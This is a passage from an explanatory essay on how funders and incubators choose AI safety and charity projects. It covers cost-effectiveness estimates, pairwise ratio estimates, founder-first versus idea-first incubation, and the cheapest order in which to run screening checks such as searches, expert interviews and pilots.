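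This is still wide, but it can be narrow enough to guide a choice. If one project's central estimate is twice the other's, it has about a 66% chance of being better. With a tenfold advantage the chance is 91%, and with a hundredfold advantage it is over 99%. Explicit estimates are therefore most useful when projects differ as much as people who favour a wide search believe they do, and they can't settle the choice between two projects of similar value.

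All these figures assume that the errors in the factors are independent. If an optimistic estimator errs in the same direction on every factor, the range for the five-factor product could approach 100,000-fold, which is the ratio between the product of all the high ends and the product of all the low ends.

### What the published models found

The Center for AI Safety measured value in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The modellers started with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. The programme leads those who become scientists to work on a topic that relevant instead of one of no use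 to safety. This gives 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 quality-adjusted research years, or 58 per million dollars.

The modellers then replaced these assumptions, a few at a time, with estimates for four programmes. The table shows research years per million dollars after each step.

| Programme | Cost and number of students | Career prospects added | Ability and topic added | Productivity, dropout and delay added |
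|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate course | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The last step had the largest effect, mainly because the modellers valued research 20% less for each year of delay. It cut the estimates for both the course and the stipends about 50-fold, so the stipends remained 18 times as cost-effective as the course. The student group's estimate fell only 20-fold, because the group included PhD students who would start their research sooner. The stipends therefore went from about 6 times as cost-effective as the student group to 2.4 times. At a high enough discount rate the student group ranked first, and at a very low one it tied for last.

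The modellers guessed most of the inputs "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them. The Atlas organisers had been too busy to discuss the inputs for Atlas. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* also warned that switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's own opinions. Another searched the published code for an assumption that certain researchers were ten times as able as average, and found that every ability setting was one.

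A university student built a similar chain in 2026 to decide on a career. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumed a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 5% reduction in that risk for each doubling of safety research, and a 30% counterfactual share. The student would contribute about 1.7 years of research, adjusted for inexperience, to a field total of 15,000. With 90 billion present and future people at stake and $4,000 as the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities, the student's calculator valued the career at $13.6 million in donations to those charities. (Multiplying the listed inputs by hand gives about half of that, so the calculator probably differs somewhere from the description.)

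The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of its members pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. The correction raises the career's estimated value about 33-fold, which matters a great deal when comparing it with malaria charities. It would not affect a choice between two careers in AI safety, since the same probability applies to both.

Other readers objected that the student had left out the possibility of doing harm. One believed that much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise. Another pointed to a model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its defaults are a 96.4% chance that a small project on AI misalignment has no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. Together, these give a 2.5% chance of helping and a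 1.1% chance of making things worse.

Users of the Rethink Priorities model enter a range for each uncertain quantity. The software draws 150,000 random values from each range, randomly selects whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires for each draw, and calculates the result. When users allow for a long future, the average value of an existential risk project switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of draws. Almost the whole average comes from a few draws in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space.

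Clatterbuck described how uncertain the value of the future is. In another colleague's calculations, the future was worth 110 million times as much under one set of assumptions about growth and risk as under another. This uncertainty makes it very hard to compare AI safety with bed nets, but the value of the future cancels out when we compare two projects that would prevent the same extinction. The comparison still depends on each project's own chance of backfiring.

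A reader of the model's announcement also asked Rethink Priorities why a huge AI misalignment project was more likely to fail than a small one. The reader expected the huge project to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire. The reader could notice this discrepancy because someone had to enter a number for each project.

Rethink Priorities (2026) has since built another model to divide donations among existing funds, including one for AI safety. It estimates each fund's effects over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk, and how quickly the value of extra money declines. It combines judgements based on 14 moral and empirical outlooks. The model is far more complex than a team with 20 ideas and a few weeks could use, and its estimates are for funds that already have staff and a record of grants.

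A simpler model shows how cancelling a shared uncertainty can narrow a comparison. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* compares work on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue any chosen goal without disaster, with work on making aligned AI good for animals. Solving alignment could cost anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, but this cost cancels out of the comparison. The result depends on how much cheaper the animal problem is to solve, which the modeller put at 3 to 30 times. Work on the animal problem came out 1.7 times as cost-effective as general alignment work, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. That range is only about 23-fold, but it includes values below 1, which would mean general alignment work is better.

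Some models replace part of the guesswork with measurements. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) multiplied each channel's views by video length, by the share of each video that people watched, and by ratings for audience quality, message accuracy and message relevance. They then divided the result by the channel's costs. The viewing figures come from YouTube, but the three ratings are judgements, and the formula doesn't estimate how much a minute of viewing reduces risk. A critic proposed further criteria in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*.

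### Estimating the ratio directly

Since shared factors cancel, an evaluator can skip them and say that project A is three times as valuable as project B. Nuño Sempere and Ozzie Gooen developed this approach at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that makes estimation software. Sempere built a tool in which an evaluator compares two items at a time and estimates how many times as valuable one is as the other.

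An evaluator can check these comparisons for consistency. If project A is worth three times as much as B, and B is worth four times as much as C, then A should be worth 12 times as much as C. An evaluator who says 5 when comparing A and C directly has to revise at least one of the three estimates. Twenty projects form 190 pairs, but the evaluator doesn't have to compare them all. A standard sorting method ranks 20 projects with at most 69 comparisons, and 19 are enough to link every project to every other.

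With only the minimum number of comparisons, errors build up along the links between projects. If A and E are connected only through B, C and D, and each of the four ratios has an independent tenfold range, the ratio of A to E has a hundredfold range. Extra comparisons between distant projects reduce this error.

Gooen later proposed recording a range for the ratio between the values of each pair of projects, instead of a separate range for each project. Separate ranges lose information about what the projects have in common. A reader who has only two projects' 170-fold ranges and divides one by the other would get the 1,450-fold range, even if two shared factors make the correct range 280-fold.

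Ratios don't show projects' absolute value unless the list includes something of known value, such as a past grant. Without that reference, evaluators could judge A to be worth three times as much as B and still not know whether either meets the funding bar. Ratios also work poorly when a project may be harmful, since it makes little sense to say that A is worth minus two of B. And a bare ratio gives critics fewer specific assumptions to challenge than a chain of factors does. Different evaluators can give very different ratios, and they can find out why only by explaining their reasoning.

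### What a critic could do with the antibiotics estimate

When a critic challenged Charity Entrepreneurship's estimates of how much a campaign would help the US antibiotics bill, the researcher who made the lower estimate defended it with the success rates of other campaigns. In 84 case studies of road safety policy, 48% of campaigns had succeeded, and in 62 studies of food fortification, 47% had. The team had scaled these rates down, but they are still weak evidence about a bill in the US Congress, and people may be more likely to write case studies of campaigns that succeeded.

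The critic's evidence was weak too. He had cited a central estimate of 2.5% from a review of lobbying research, but the review's writer joined the discussion to say that the figure was only illustrative and came from a rough sense of the studies. After this exchange, nobody had a reliable number for the campaign's effect.

The critic had used the spreadsheet to check that this hardly mattered, since even an increase of 0.03 percentage points gave a year of healthy life for $35. If the cost is inversely proportional to the effect, the team's higher estimate of a 12.5-point increase implies about 8 cents per year of healthy life. A result that good is a reason to look for a mistake elsewhere in the calculation.

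A reader did find a likely error when he asked whether the model compared the bill with a world in which no new antibiotics are ever developed. A staff member at Charity Entrepreneurship believed that the comparison allowed for a few new drugs, but agreed that it was probably too optimistic. If half of the benefit would have come anyway, the $35 becomes $70. Unlike the first dispute, which was about how well lobbying works, this one was about how much of the benefit would have come without the campaign. People arguing in general terms about whether the campaign was promising might never have discussed that.

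Published numbers still need explanation. In the team's model of guidelines for dual-use research, "leakage" meant researchers moving their work to places where the guidelines did not apply, but the same reader took it to mean pathogens escaping from laboratories.

### Whether invented inputs are worth multiplying

A product of guesses is still a guess, just as a weighted total of guesses is. Wide ranges don't fully solve this, because someone has to guess the ranges too. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that ranges can create a "false sense of confidence" when researchers have only replaced their ignorance with an arbitrary distribution. A range also leaves out the chance that the whole calculation is wrong, for example because it omits harm or counts only technical research. If a team ranks many such estimates, the top project will often be there partly because errors inflated its estimate.

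The modellers reply that people who refuse to write down estimates still rely on them. A funder who prefers a policy fellowship to a security project has implicitly judged how likely each is to work and how much it would matter if it did. Rethink Priorities argued that there is little reason to think these unstated models are better than explicit ones, and that writing them down at least lets people see which assumptions drive the result.

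This is a good answer to someone who would choose by intuition, but it doesn't show that the explicit estimate is more accurate. An experienced grantmaker may have learned things about a field that are hard to put into a chain of five factors. Modellers may also steer towards the answer they expect. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* reports that the result matched the modeller's intuition, and acknowledges that he might have adjusted the inputs subconsciously. It also notes that some inputs reflected the same background beliefs, although the model treated them as independent.

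Nick Laing, a reader of the 2026 announcement, similarly complained to Rethink Priorities that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices will reflect the backgrounds of the people who make them, most of whom seemed to come from animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Marcus Davis replied for the organisation that nobody in the field is unbiased, which is why it publishes its assumptions, and he invited critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong. This reply only partly answers Laing's complaint, because a small tilt in each of a hundred inputs could change the result a great deal without any single input looking unreasonable.

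Publishing estimates also helps only if somebody checks them, and in AI safety there are few published estimates to check. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggested several reasons: few people are good at this kind of analysis, publishing criticism of colleagues is uncomfortable in a small field, and large funders gain little from publishing their estimates because they can show them to donors privately. In April 2026 Chen said that Manifund, the funding platform he works with, had no further analyses under way after the one on YouTube channels.

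## The case for starting from founders and well-informed insiders

Researchers usually score a project or estimate its cost-effectiveness before anyone is running it. People who prefer to start from founders think these assessments leave out much of what determines a project's value. The same plan for a policy programme could become a respected fellowship under one pair of founders and fail under another, and the researcher who scores the plan doesn't know which pair will run it.

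Suppose the best idea on a list is worth 10 units if its founders succeed, and the fifth-best is worth 5. Suppose also that strong founders succeed 40% of the time and average founders 10%. The expected value is then 1 unit for average founders with the best idea and 2 units for strong founders with the fifth-best.

Strong founders would produce 4 units with the best idea, so these numbers alone don't justify letting founders choose. The argument also requires that founders do better work on their own ideas. If the strong founders' chance of success fell from 40% to 15% when they took on somebody else's idea, they would produce only 1.5 units with the best idea and should keep their own. Switching to an idea that is twice as good produces more only if their chance of success falls by less than half.

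A project will probably do somewhat worse if its founder was given the idea. A founder who has thought about a problem for years has probably already rejected several versions of the plan and knows what to try if the current one fails, while one who receives a written proposal has to learn all this from scratch. Some of the funders Snodin spoke to in 2023 suspected that giving people ideas works less well than letting them find their own. In 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote in the *Frequently Asked Questions* on its call for AI safety founders that it expected the best founders to have strong opinions about how to reduce catastrophic risk.

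Insiders also have information that generalists lack. Someone who has worked in AI policy for years may know that the official whose support a project needs has already turned down a similar one, or that a good candidate to run it is about to leave their job. A scoring table has no column for such facts, and a researcher who spends two minutes on an idea is unlikely to discover them.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, defended a related way of choosing grants, which it called hits-based giving. If a few great successes produce most of a funder's impact, the funder can tolerate many failures, and the conviction of one well-informed advocate may outweigh a lack of consensus. Suppose five people assess two projects. All five value the first at 3 units. Four think the second is worthless, but the fifth, who knows the field much better, values it at 10. The second project's average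 is 2, so a funder who averages the opinions would choose the first. But suppose the second project is worth 10 if the fifth person is right and nothing otherwise. It is then the better choice whenever that person has more than a 30% chance of being right.

That threshold rises quickly if the project could do harm. If the project would be worth −5 when the specialist is wrong, the specialist would need more than a 53% chance of being right. Almost every proposal also has at least one enthusiast, usually the person who wrote it, so the argument helps only a funder who can tell which advocates are well informed.

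### Rethink Priorities' incubation work in 2023

Rethink Priorities took the opposite approach in 2023, choosing ideas first and then looking for founders. According to Snodin, it spent about 2.5 staff-years on this between April and December. Four researchers worked on it full time, and from August the organisation's Special Projects team provided the equivalent of one more person to help find and support founders. The researchers were fairly junior generalists with one to five years' experience working on existential risk, although between them they had co-founded Condor Camp and another organisation. They first considered projects to reduce any existential risk, but narrowed their focus to AI after a couple of months because growing public awareness seemed to make AI projects more tractable.

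The team scored about 300 ideas and seriously considered 19. It searched for founders for four of these and ended with one founding team, which was due to start work on the policy careers programme in January 2024. The team also ran one AI advocacy project itself, which took another 0.4 staff-years. Snodin counted this project as a major result too, though a smaller one than the launch.

From this record Snodin estimated, very roughly, that five people with similar skills would launch two projects a year, or one per 2.5 staff-years. He based this estimate on a single launch that had not quite happened yet. The team's original goal was one launch by the end of October, and he considered the delay of about two months only a small-to-moderate reason to doubt its ability to carry out its plan.

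Rethink Priorities nevertheless stopped looking for outside founders by default and began to consider other ways to support important projects, such as running them itself. Snodin gave three main reasons, the first being money. He found the funding bar higher than he had expected, even allowing for the losses of 2022, and large funders took longer to decide. These funders were also sceptical about incubation. They weren't sure the field needed more projects rather than improvements to existing ones, and they doubted this team would be especially good at finding strong founders. Snodin also thought new projects were less valuable when funding was so scarce.

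His second reason was that AI projects were harder to incubate than other projects to reduce existential risk. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also needed a strong motivation to reduce extreme risks, because these projects could easily do harm. Experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, whom the team had hoped to recruit, were therefore much less suitable. Some ideas, such as a new research agenda, needed only an existing team willing to take them on, not a new organisation. A reader of Snodin's account had reached the same view and thought that larger think tanks, which already have staff, money and a reputation, could often start projects more effectively.

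The third reason was a shortage of founders. Few candidates for the policy programme knew much about careers in US policy, and Snodin found fewer promising leads through sources such as 80,000 Hours than he had expected. He was especially unsure of this conclusion because the team had run only one full search and could not offer founders much financial security. Rethink Priorities had advertised a stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month for the pilot, which may have put off the most experienced people.

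### Ideas, money and founders

Scarce funding would have hurt the team however it chose its ideas, and might have hurt a founder-led search more. In 2023 Rethink Priorities sought money for a "founder in residence", who would have spent a 12-month contract studying one part of existential risk and then starting whichever project suited them best. A founder like this needs a salary before there is a project to fund. Snodin listed the scheme among the approaches the team had not tried, and reported that money for such programmes was very hard to get.

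The shortage of founders is more relevant to how a team should choose ideas. Once the team had settled on a policy programme, it needed people who knew US policy careers. If it had started with the most capable people available, it could have looked for a project that suited them. Several promising founders who already knew the field asked the team for help unprompted, but it could not offer them much. Snodin suggested that a future incubator could seek out such people and design proposals around them.

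He also came to feel that the weighted factor model "wasn't the best choice" for finding projects. He thought it would have been better to learn in depth what people at the centre of AI safety believed, or to build up knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US AI policy, before considering specific ideas. When a reader asked why, he described his view as an intuition-based "hot take" and gave four reasons for it.

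He remembered the scores as not very different from the team's first intuitions. This is hard to interpret because the same people supplied both. The scores may have just recorded what they already thought, in which case the scoring added little. But if their intuitions were good, the ranking was good too.

Another reason was that the scorers had only a limited understanding of each project. This is mainly a criticism of scoring an idea in two minutes, since a cost-effectiveness estimate made by the same people in that time would have had the same weakness.

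His other two reasons support the use of insiders more directly. He had come to believe that the context people at the centre of AI safety have outweighs the risk of bias and groupthink. He also thought that a team needs to understand a project and its field deeply to decide what, if anything, anyone should do and what kind of founder to look for.

Rethink Priorities asked insiders to review the top ideas on its list. But the team used generalists' scores to choose which ideas the insiders saw, so it could have dropped an idea that only a specialist would appreciate before any specialist saw it. We can't tell whether this happened, because the team did not run an insider-led search for comparison. Snodin was also surprised to find at least one area more crowded than the team's research had suggested, which an insider might have told them in a single conversation.

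### What became of the policy programme

The founders Rethink Priorities recruited were Coby Joseph, who had started a university-based charity, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked at a legal software company. Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* describes their plan to spend four to six months, starting in January 2024, designing and running a pilot. A $25,000 grant would pay for venues and logistics, and Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to support the founders for up to four months while they looked for other funding.

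Renan Araujo, who made the grant through Manifund, disclosed that he had worked on the incubation team and would help govern the project. He thought the experiment was valuable partly because others could learn from it, since nobody else working on existential risk had recruited founders through a formal hiring process and then given them dedicated support. The application listed three ways the project could fail: too little money, a poorly designed pilot, and founders who could not work well together, having never worked together before.

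More than a year after the grant, Manifund still listed the project as active and showed no closing report. Neither the founders nor Rethink Priorities appears to have published results, so we don't know whether the pilot led any students into policy careers. It may have succeeded under another name, or the founders may have stopped without writing about it. Either way, other incubators have not received the information Araujo hoped the project would produce.

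### An earlier incubator that tried both orders

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which Open Philanthropy funded, looked for ways to start organisations that would benefit the long-term future. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran it from April 2020 to May 2021, using about two staff-years and $300,000. Unlike Rethink Priorities, they tried starting both from people and from ideas.

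For the first approach, the organisers chose ten aspiring founders who were not committed to any idea and gave them ten weeks of part-time coaching and contact with advisers. One participant dropped out, and the rest formed seven groups, five of which applied for up to $100,000 each. Funders were willing to support three of the five in some form, but only one participant accepted an offer, which was $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways to protect people's lives and productivity. The organisers found that funders didn't fully trust the participants to make their ideas work unsupervised, and admitted that their enthusiasm had kept them from seeing the limits of the participants' expertise.

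For the second approach, the incubator took 15 ideas from existing lists and looked for a respected person to be each one's "patron" and advise on what it needed and who might lead it. It contacted 50 potential founders, and about a quarter applied. Only one idea reached the point where its patron evaluated candidates. The others stalled because patrons lost enthusiasm, the ideas needed more work, or the incubator could not promise to be around to help.

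Neither approach achieved much, but the trials were too small and too short to show which was better. The project closed mainly because one of its leaders took another job, another went to graduate school, and the third did not want to run it alone. One of them also doubted its value. Its output was about the same as that of Rethink Priorities in 2023, which produced one founding team from 2.5 staff-years.

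More than 250 people answered the organisers' survey of possible founders, but fewer than 25 had a strong record both in starting things and in work on the long-term future. Experts they consulted could not name an obvious top-priority project, and most thought the best ideas depended on who was available. This is good evidence that a ranking of projects is incomplete if it ignores who would found them. One critic thought the organisers asked for too much experience, since the founders of several successful effective altruist organisations had not founded anything similar before.

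### How funders and incubators choose now

Snodin expected funding to improve within one or two years, and it has. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million and announced Project Tailwind, its call for founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for the same funder, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on very few people to vet projects and recruit founders.

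Founders are apparently still scarce. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and offers a reward for referring a successful founder. The smallest grants, for developing an idea and building a team, start at $200,000, about three times the starting money that Rethink Priorities set aside for its policy programme. The largest can exceed $200 million. If founders are still hard to find with this much money available, low pay was probably not the only reason the 2023 search struggled.

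Project Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives but lets founders propose others. Coefficient Giving's *We want the world's top talent at the helm* explains that promising candidates submit their track record, capabilities and vision for the project, and that especially strong candidates can go straight to a short pitch meeting. The funder also advises candidates to talk first to people who may already be doing the work, because it sometimes fits better in an existing organisation.

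The same funder sometimes starts from a gap in the field instead. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), written by the head of its AI governance and policy team, describes how staff outline a project to fill the gap, find a suitable founder, persuade that person to take the money, and then reshape the project around the founder's strengths and views. He thought this had worked very well several times, but it takes much more staff time than assessing applications. It is a compromise between the two orders, since insiders choose the problem and the founder has a large say in the solution.

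Other programmes differ in how settled a founder's plan must be. Manifund's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* describes Catalyze's plan to vet both the applicants and their proposed research directions. Eleven organisations took part in Catalyze's London pilot in the winter of 2024/25, and some soon received their first funding. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offers three to six teams a six-month residency from January 2027. It requires founders to have already decided what to build and tested the plan on people who know the field. Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator, looks for technically strong teams that care about safety and publishes a list of companies it would like to see started.

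Two further examples, Halcyon Futures and Atlas Computing, are near opposite ends of the range. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, describes Halcyon Futures as identifying leaders in business, policy and academia and helping them take on ambitious projects. Atlas Computing, which appears in *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, identifies a problem that nobody is responsible for, drafts milestones, finds early funders and only then recruits an expert to lead the work.

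| Programme | Starting point | What is left to the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Halcyon Futures | A promising leader | Much of the choice of project |
| Project Tailwind | A strong founder with a vision | The idea, with a list for guidance |
| Catalyze pilot | An applicant, often with a research direction | The research direction and co-founder |
| Constellation residency | A founder with a tested plan | The idea, before applying |
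| Coefficient Giving's headhunting | A gap in the field | The shape of the project |
| Atlas Computing | A problem with no owner | Leading work that others have outlined |

There is little evidence about which of these works best. Seldon reports that companies from its first group raised substantial further funding and won contracts with AI developers. This shows that investors and customers wanted what the companies offered, but a company can grow without reducing catastrophic risk. No programme seems to have compared founders who brought an idea with founders who accepted one.

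### Good ideas without the right founders

Some of the clearest evidence that founders matter comes from Charity Entrepreneurship, which usually researches ideas first and then matches them with talented generalists. In April 2026 Ambitious Impact announced a separate track for specialists. Charity Entrepreneurship explained that it had put forward one idea, advocacy to reduce salt in processed food, in five rounds in a row without finding the right founders. It estimated that the work in Indonesia would provide a year of healthy life for $1, among the best results it had ever modelled, but there will be no benefit until someone founds the charity.

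The track's other idea is advocacy for more effective foreign aid. Charity Entrepreneurship first recommended it in 2022, and founders started the Center for Effective Aid Policy, which closed in 2024. In its post-mortem, the Center said its staff had struggled to persuade aid agencies because they had no existing relationships with people there. Charity Entrepreneurship now wants someone who has spent years in an aid agency or a closely related organisation, and will probably pair that person with a generalist.

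Both cases show the limits of scoring an idea without a founder, but Charity Entrepreneurship did not respond by letting founders choose. Applicants to its specialist track apply to start a particular charity that researchers have already selected. For the standard cohort that began in September 2026, Ambitious Impact accepted only people who did not already have their own idea for a global health organisation. By contrast, Charity Entrepreneurship expected more applicants to bring their own ideas to a special round on philanthropy. Researchers can learn a lot about health projects from published data, so it makes sense to give founders more say in fields where such data are scarce, including AI safety.

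The failure to find founders might also be evidence against the idea. Charity Entrepreneurship blames the salt project's five unsuccessful rounds on the kind of people who applied. But some applicants may have turned the project down because they thought governments and food companies would be harder to persuade than the cost-effectiveness model assumed. A specialist may be able to say which explanation is right.

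### When insiders and founders are wrong

The people at the centre of AI safety often know each other, read the same arguments and depend on the same few funders, so ten of them can easily make the same mistake. They may also prefer projects that would help their own work. Snodin knew of the risk of groupthink and judged that insiders' knowledge outweighed it, but he offered no test of this.

An insider's enthusiasm may also be shallow. In the 2021 matching trial, 22% of the prospective patrons became less keen on their ideas as they discussed them in more detail. They knew their fields well, but many of the ideas were only a few sentences long, and nobody had worked out what they would involve in practice. Asking insiders for facts as well as opinions can reduce both problems. A researcher can check the answer to "Who has tried this, and why did they stop?", whereas an insider who is asked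 "Is this promising?" is likely to repeat a view that colleagues share.

Founders have a different bias, because they want their own idea to be good. They may have spent months on it, and they need to sound confident when they ask for money. Constellation partly guards against this by asking applicants how they have tested their plans and requiring references. A founder can also apply a funnel to her own ideas, as Bos did before starting Catalyze, which forces her to compare her favourites with dozens of alternatives.

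The most serious objection is that a strong team can work on the wrong thing. In the earlier example, founders were right to keep their own idea because the alternative was only twice as good. If it were ten times as good, they should switch unless switching would cut their chance of success by more than 90%. Anyone who believes the best projects are 10 or 100 times better than average therefore has good reason not to leave the choice to founders, unless capable founders already tend to pick from the top of the range. Skill also makes a harmful project more dangerous, as when a persuasive founder promotes a bad policy.

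Defenders of founder-first selection can reply that good founders notice when a project is failing and change course. This argument is strong in ordinary business, where a company with a bad product soon runs out of customers, but weaker in AI safety. Coefficient Giving itself warns founders that feedback in AI safety is limited and that even a for-profit's revenue may not track its impact. A capable team could hire well, publish regularly and raise money for years without learning that its work makes no difference to the risk.

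## Which checks to run first

A team needs to check an idea before anyone commits years of work to it, whether the idea came from a longlist or a founder's proposal. Some checks take half an hour and others take months, and any of them can show that the idea is not worth pursuing. If an early check shows this, the team can skip the rest.

The table lists seven common checks, with rough costs for one idea.

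| Check | What it can reveal | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone already do this? | A similar programme, or one that closed | 1 hour |
| Is there a plausible path to lower risk? | A missing step between the project's activities and any change in risk | 1 hour |
| Could it do harm? | Dangerous information, or damage to other people's work | 1 hour |
| Could anyone run it? | A need for skills or contacts that almost nobody has | 1 hour |
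| Rough arithmetic | A benefit too small to justify the cost, even on generous assumptions | 30 minutes |
| Expert interview | Failed attempts, political obstacles, unpublished plans | 6 hours, with preparation and notes |
| Pilot | Whether people want the project and the plan works in practice | 200 hours or more |

For the student policy programme, checking the path means writing down every step between a workshop and a lower risk from AI. Students would have to get government posts, gain some influence over AI rules and use it well. If nobody can explain how one of these steps would happen, the team has a reason to stop. To check whether anyone could run the programme, a researcher could try to name five suitable people who might be available.

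The time required varies more for pilots than for the other checks. The founders of the policy programme planned to spend four to six months on theirs, or well over 1,000 hours for two people working full time. Rethink Priorities reports that Condor Camp spent a year on experiments after its first pilot before a new director took over.

What a team can learn from interviews depends on whom it asks. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Expert View* distinguishes specialists, who know one niche in detail, from domain experts, who can compare projects within a field, and broad experts, such as funders, who can compare fields. Experts may know about a study a year before it is published, and they can suggest other people to ask. Many won't estimate a project's chance of success, but they will often say which of two projects would cost more. Their main weakness is that they tend to judge new ideas more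 harshly than projects they already support. Charity Entrepreneurship found many of its experts by asking other experts, which can leave a team talking to a single circle of friends.

### Checks that every idea must pass

In the simplest case, an idea has to pass every check, the team stops at the first failure, and the results of the checks are independent. The team can then minimize the expected effort by running the checks in increasing order of effort divided by probability of rejection.

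To see why, take two neighbouring checks. One costs c₁ hours and rejects an idea with probability q₁, and the other costs c₂ and rejects with probability q₂. The team pays for the later check only if the idea passes the earlier one, so the two orders have these expected costs:

c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ or c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁

The left-hand order is cheaper when q₁c₂ is greater than q₂c₁, or equivalently when c₁/q₁ is less than c₂/q₂. Swapping the two checks doesn't change the cost of any other check, because the same ideas reach the pair and the same ideas pass it. The team can therefore sort the whole list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.

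Here is an example with four of the checks and invented rejection rates.

| Check | Hours | Chance of rejection | Hours ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for existing work | 1 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Expert interview | 6 | 40% | 15 |
| Harm check | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| Pilot | 200 | 50% | 400 |

In this order, the expected cost per idea is

1 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 200 ≈ 85 hours

If the team runs the pilot first and keeps the rest in the same order, the expected time is about 203 hours. Moving the harm check ahead of the interview adds about four minutes to the 85 hours. Nearly all of the time saved comes from putting the pilot last, so a team doesn't need precise rejection rates to benefit from the rule.

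About 20% of ideas pass all four checks. If each check has a fixed pass mark, the order of the checks doesn't change which ideas pass, but it does change how many the team has time to examine. With 1,000 hours, a team that runs the pilot last can examine about 12 ideas and expect two to pass, while a team that runs it first can examine about five and expect one to pass.

This rule is older than the field of existential risk. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) traces it to independent work by Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969. The rule solves what Mitten called the least-cost testing sequence problem. A typical application is the final inspection of a manufactured item, which has to pass every test before it leaves the factory. The same problem arises in searching a database for records that meet several conditions, each of which takes time to check. In *Sequential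 testing problem* (2025), Ünlüyurt reviewed the past two decades of research and found many new algorithms but very few applications that used real data, so the practical benefits are much less well established than the mathematics.

### Looking for failures early

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, recommended a similar rule in his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, and often found when he reached the hard part that the whole plan was unworkable. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because that part may take a long time and still be likely to succeed.

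One of his examples has an easy task that takes 30 minutes and fails 10% of the time, and a hard task that takes four hours and fails 60% of the time. If he only learns at the end of a task whether it has failed, he should do the easy one first. This saves an average of 24 minutes of unnecessary work (10% of four hours), while starting with the hard one saves 18 minutes (60% of half an hour). But if a failure can show up at any point during a task, he starts with the task that has the higher value of −ln(1 − q)/c, where q is the chance of failure and c is the time the full task takes. By this measure, the hard task narrowly comes first.

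The same distinction affects how long a pilot takes. The 85-hour estimate assumes the team completes all 200 hours even when the pilot is going badly. If failure is equally likely to become apparent in each hour the pilot continues, and the team stops as soon as it does, the average pilot lasts about 144 hours. The expected time per idea then falls to about 63 hours.

Steinhardt also advised looking for a quick test of each part of a project before carrying out any part in full. The founders could advertise the policy programme at one university and count the applications before running a pilot. If this takes 10 hours and rules out half of the ideas that would fail the full pilot, the expected time per idea falls from 85 hours to about 69, and the same ideas pass in the end.

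Steinhardt says he made little research progress for over a year before adopting this approach and completed a project about every four months afterwards, though other changes also helped. This is one researcher's account of his own productivity, and failure was much easier to recognize in his work in mathematics and machine learning than it would be in a project to reduce existential risk.

### When the simple rule fails

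Checks often reject the same ideas. An expert will probably know about many of the programmes that an hour of searching would find. In the extreme case, the expert would reject every idea that the search rejects, plus a few more. The search would still reject 30% of ideas and the interview 40%, but together they would reject only 40% instead of 58%. More weak ideas would reach the pilot, and the expected time would rise from 85 hours to about 120. A team therefore gains more from checks that detect different faults than from several that detect the same one.

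Overlap can also change the best order. In that extreme case, the interview would reject only one in seven of the ideas that had passed the search. Its ratio would rise from 15 to 42, so the harm check should come before the interview. The best next step may also depend on what the team has just learned. If the search turns up a similar programme that closed last year, the researcher should probably call its founder next.

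Teams have no data on how the results of their checks are related, and this is the main obstacle to finding the order that takes the least work. Ünlüyurt explains that finding this order for related checks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but a computer can easily compare all 5,040 possible orders of seven checks.

Some checks take less time when done together. Once a researcher has arranged a call with an expert, asking about possible harms and potential founders takes only a few more minutes. Arranging a second call just because the harm check comes later in the list would waste time.

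Experts' time is also limited in a way that researchers' time is not, because an expert may answer one well-prepared request and ignore the fourth. In the example, a team with 100 ideas would need 70 interviews if it held them right after the search. It would need only 34 if it first ran the harm check and three other desk checks that each rejected 20% of ideas. If the team counts each hour of an expert's time as ten of its own, a six-hour interview that includes one hour with the expert counts as 15 hours. Its ratio then rises from 15 to 37.5, which puts it behind the harm check.

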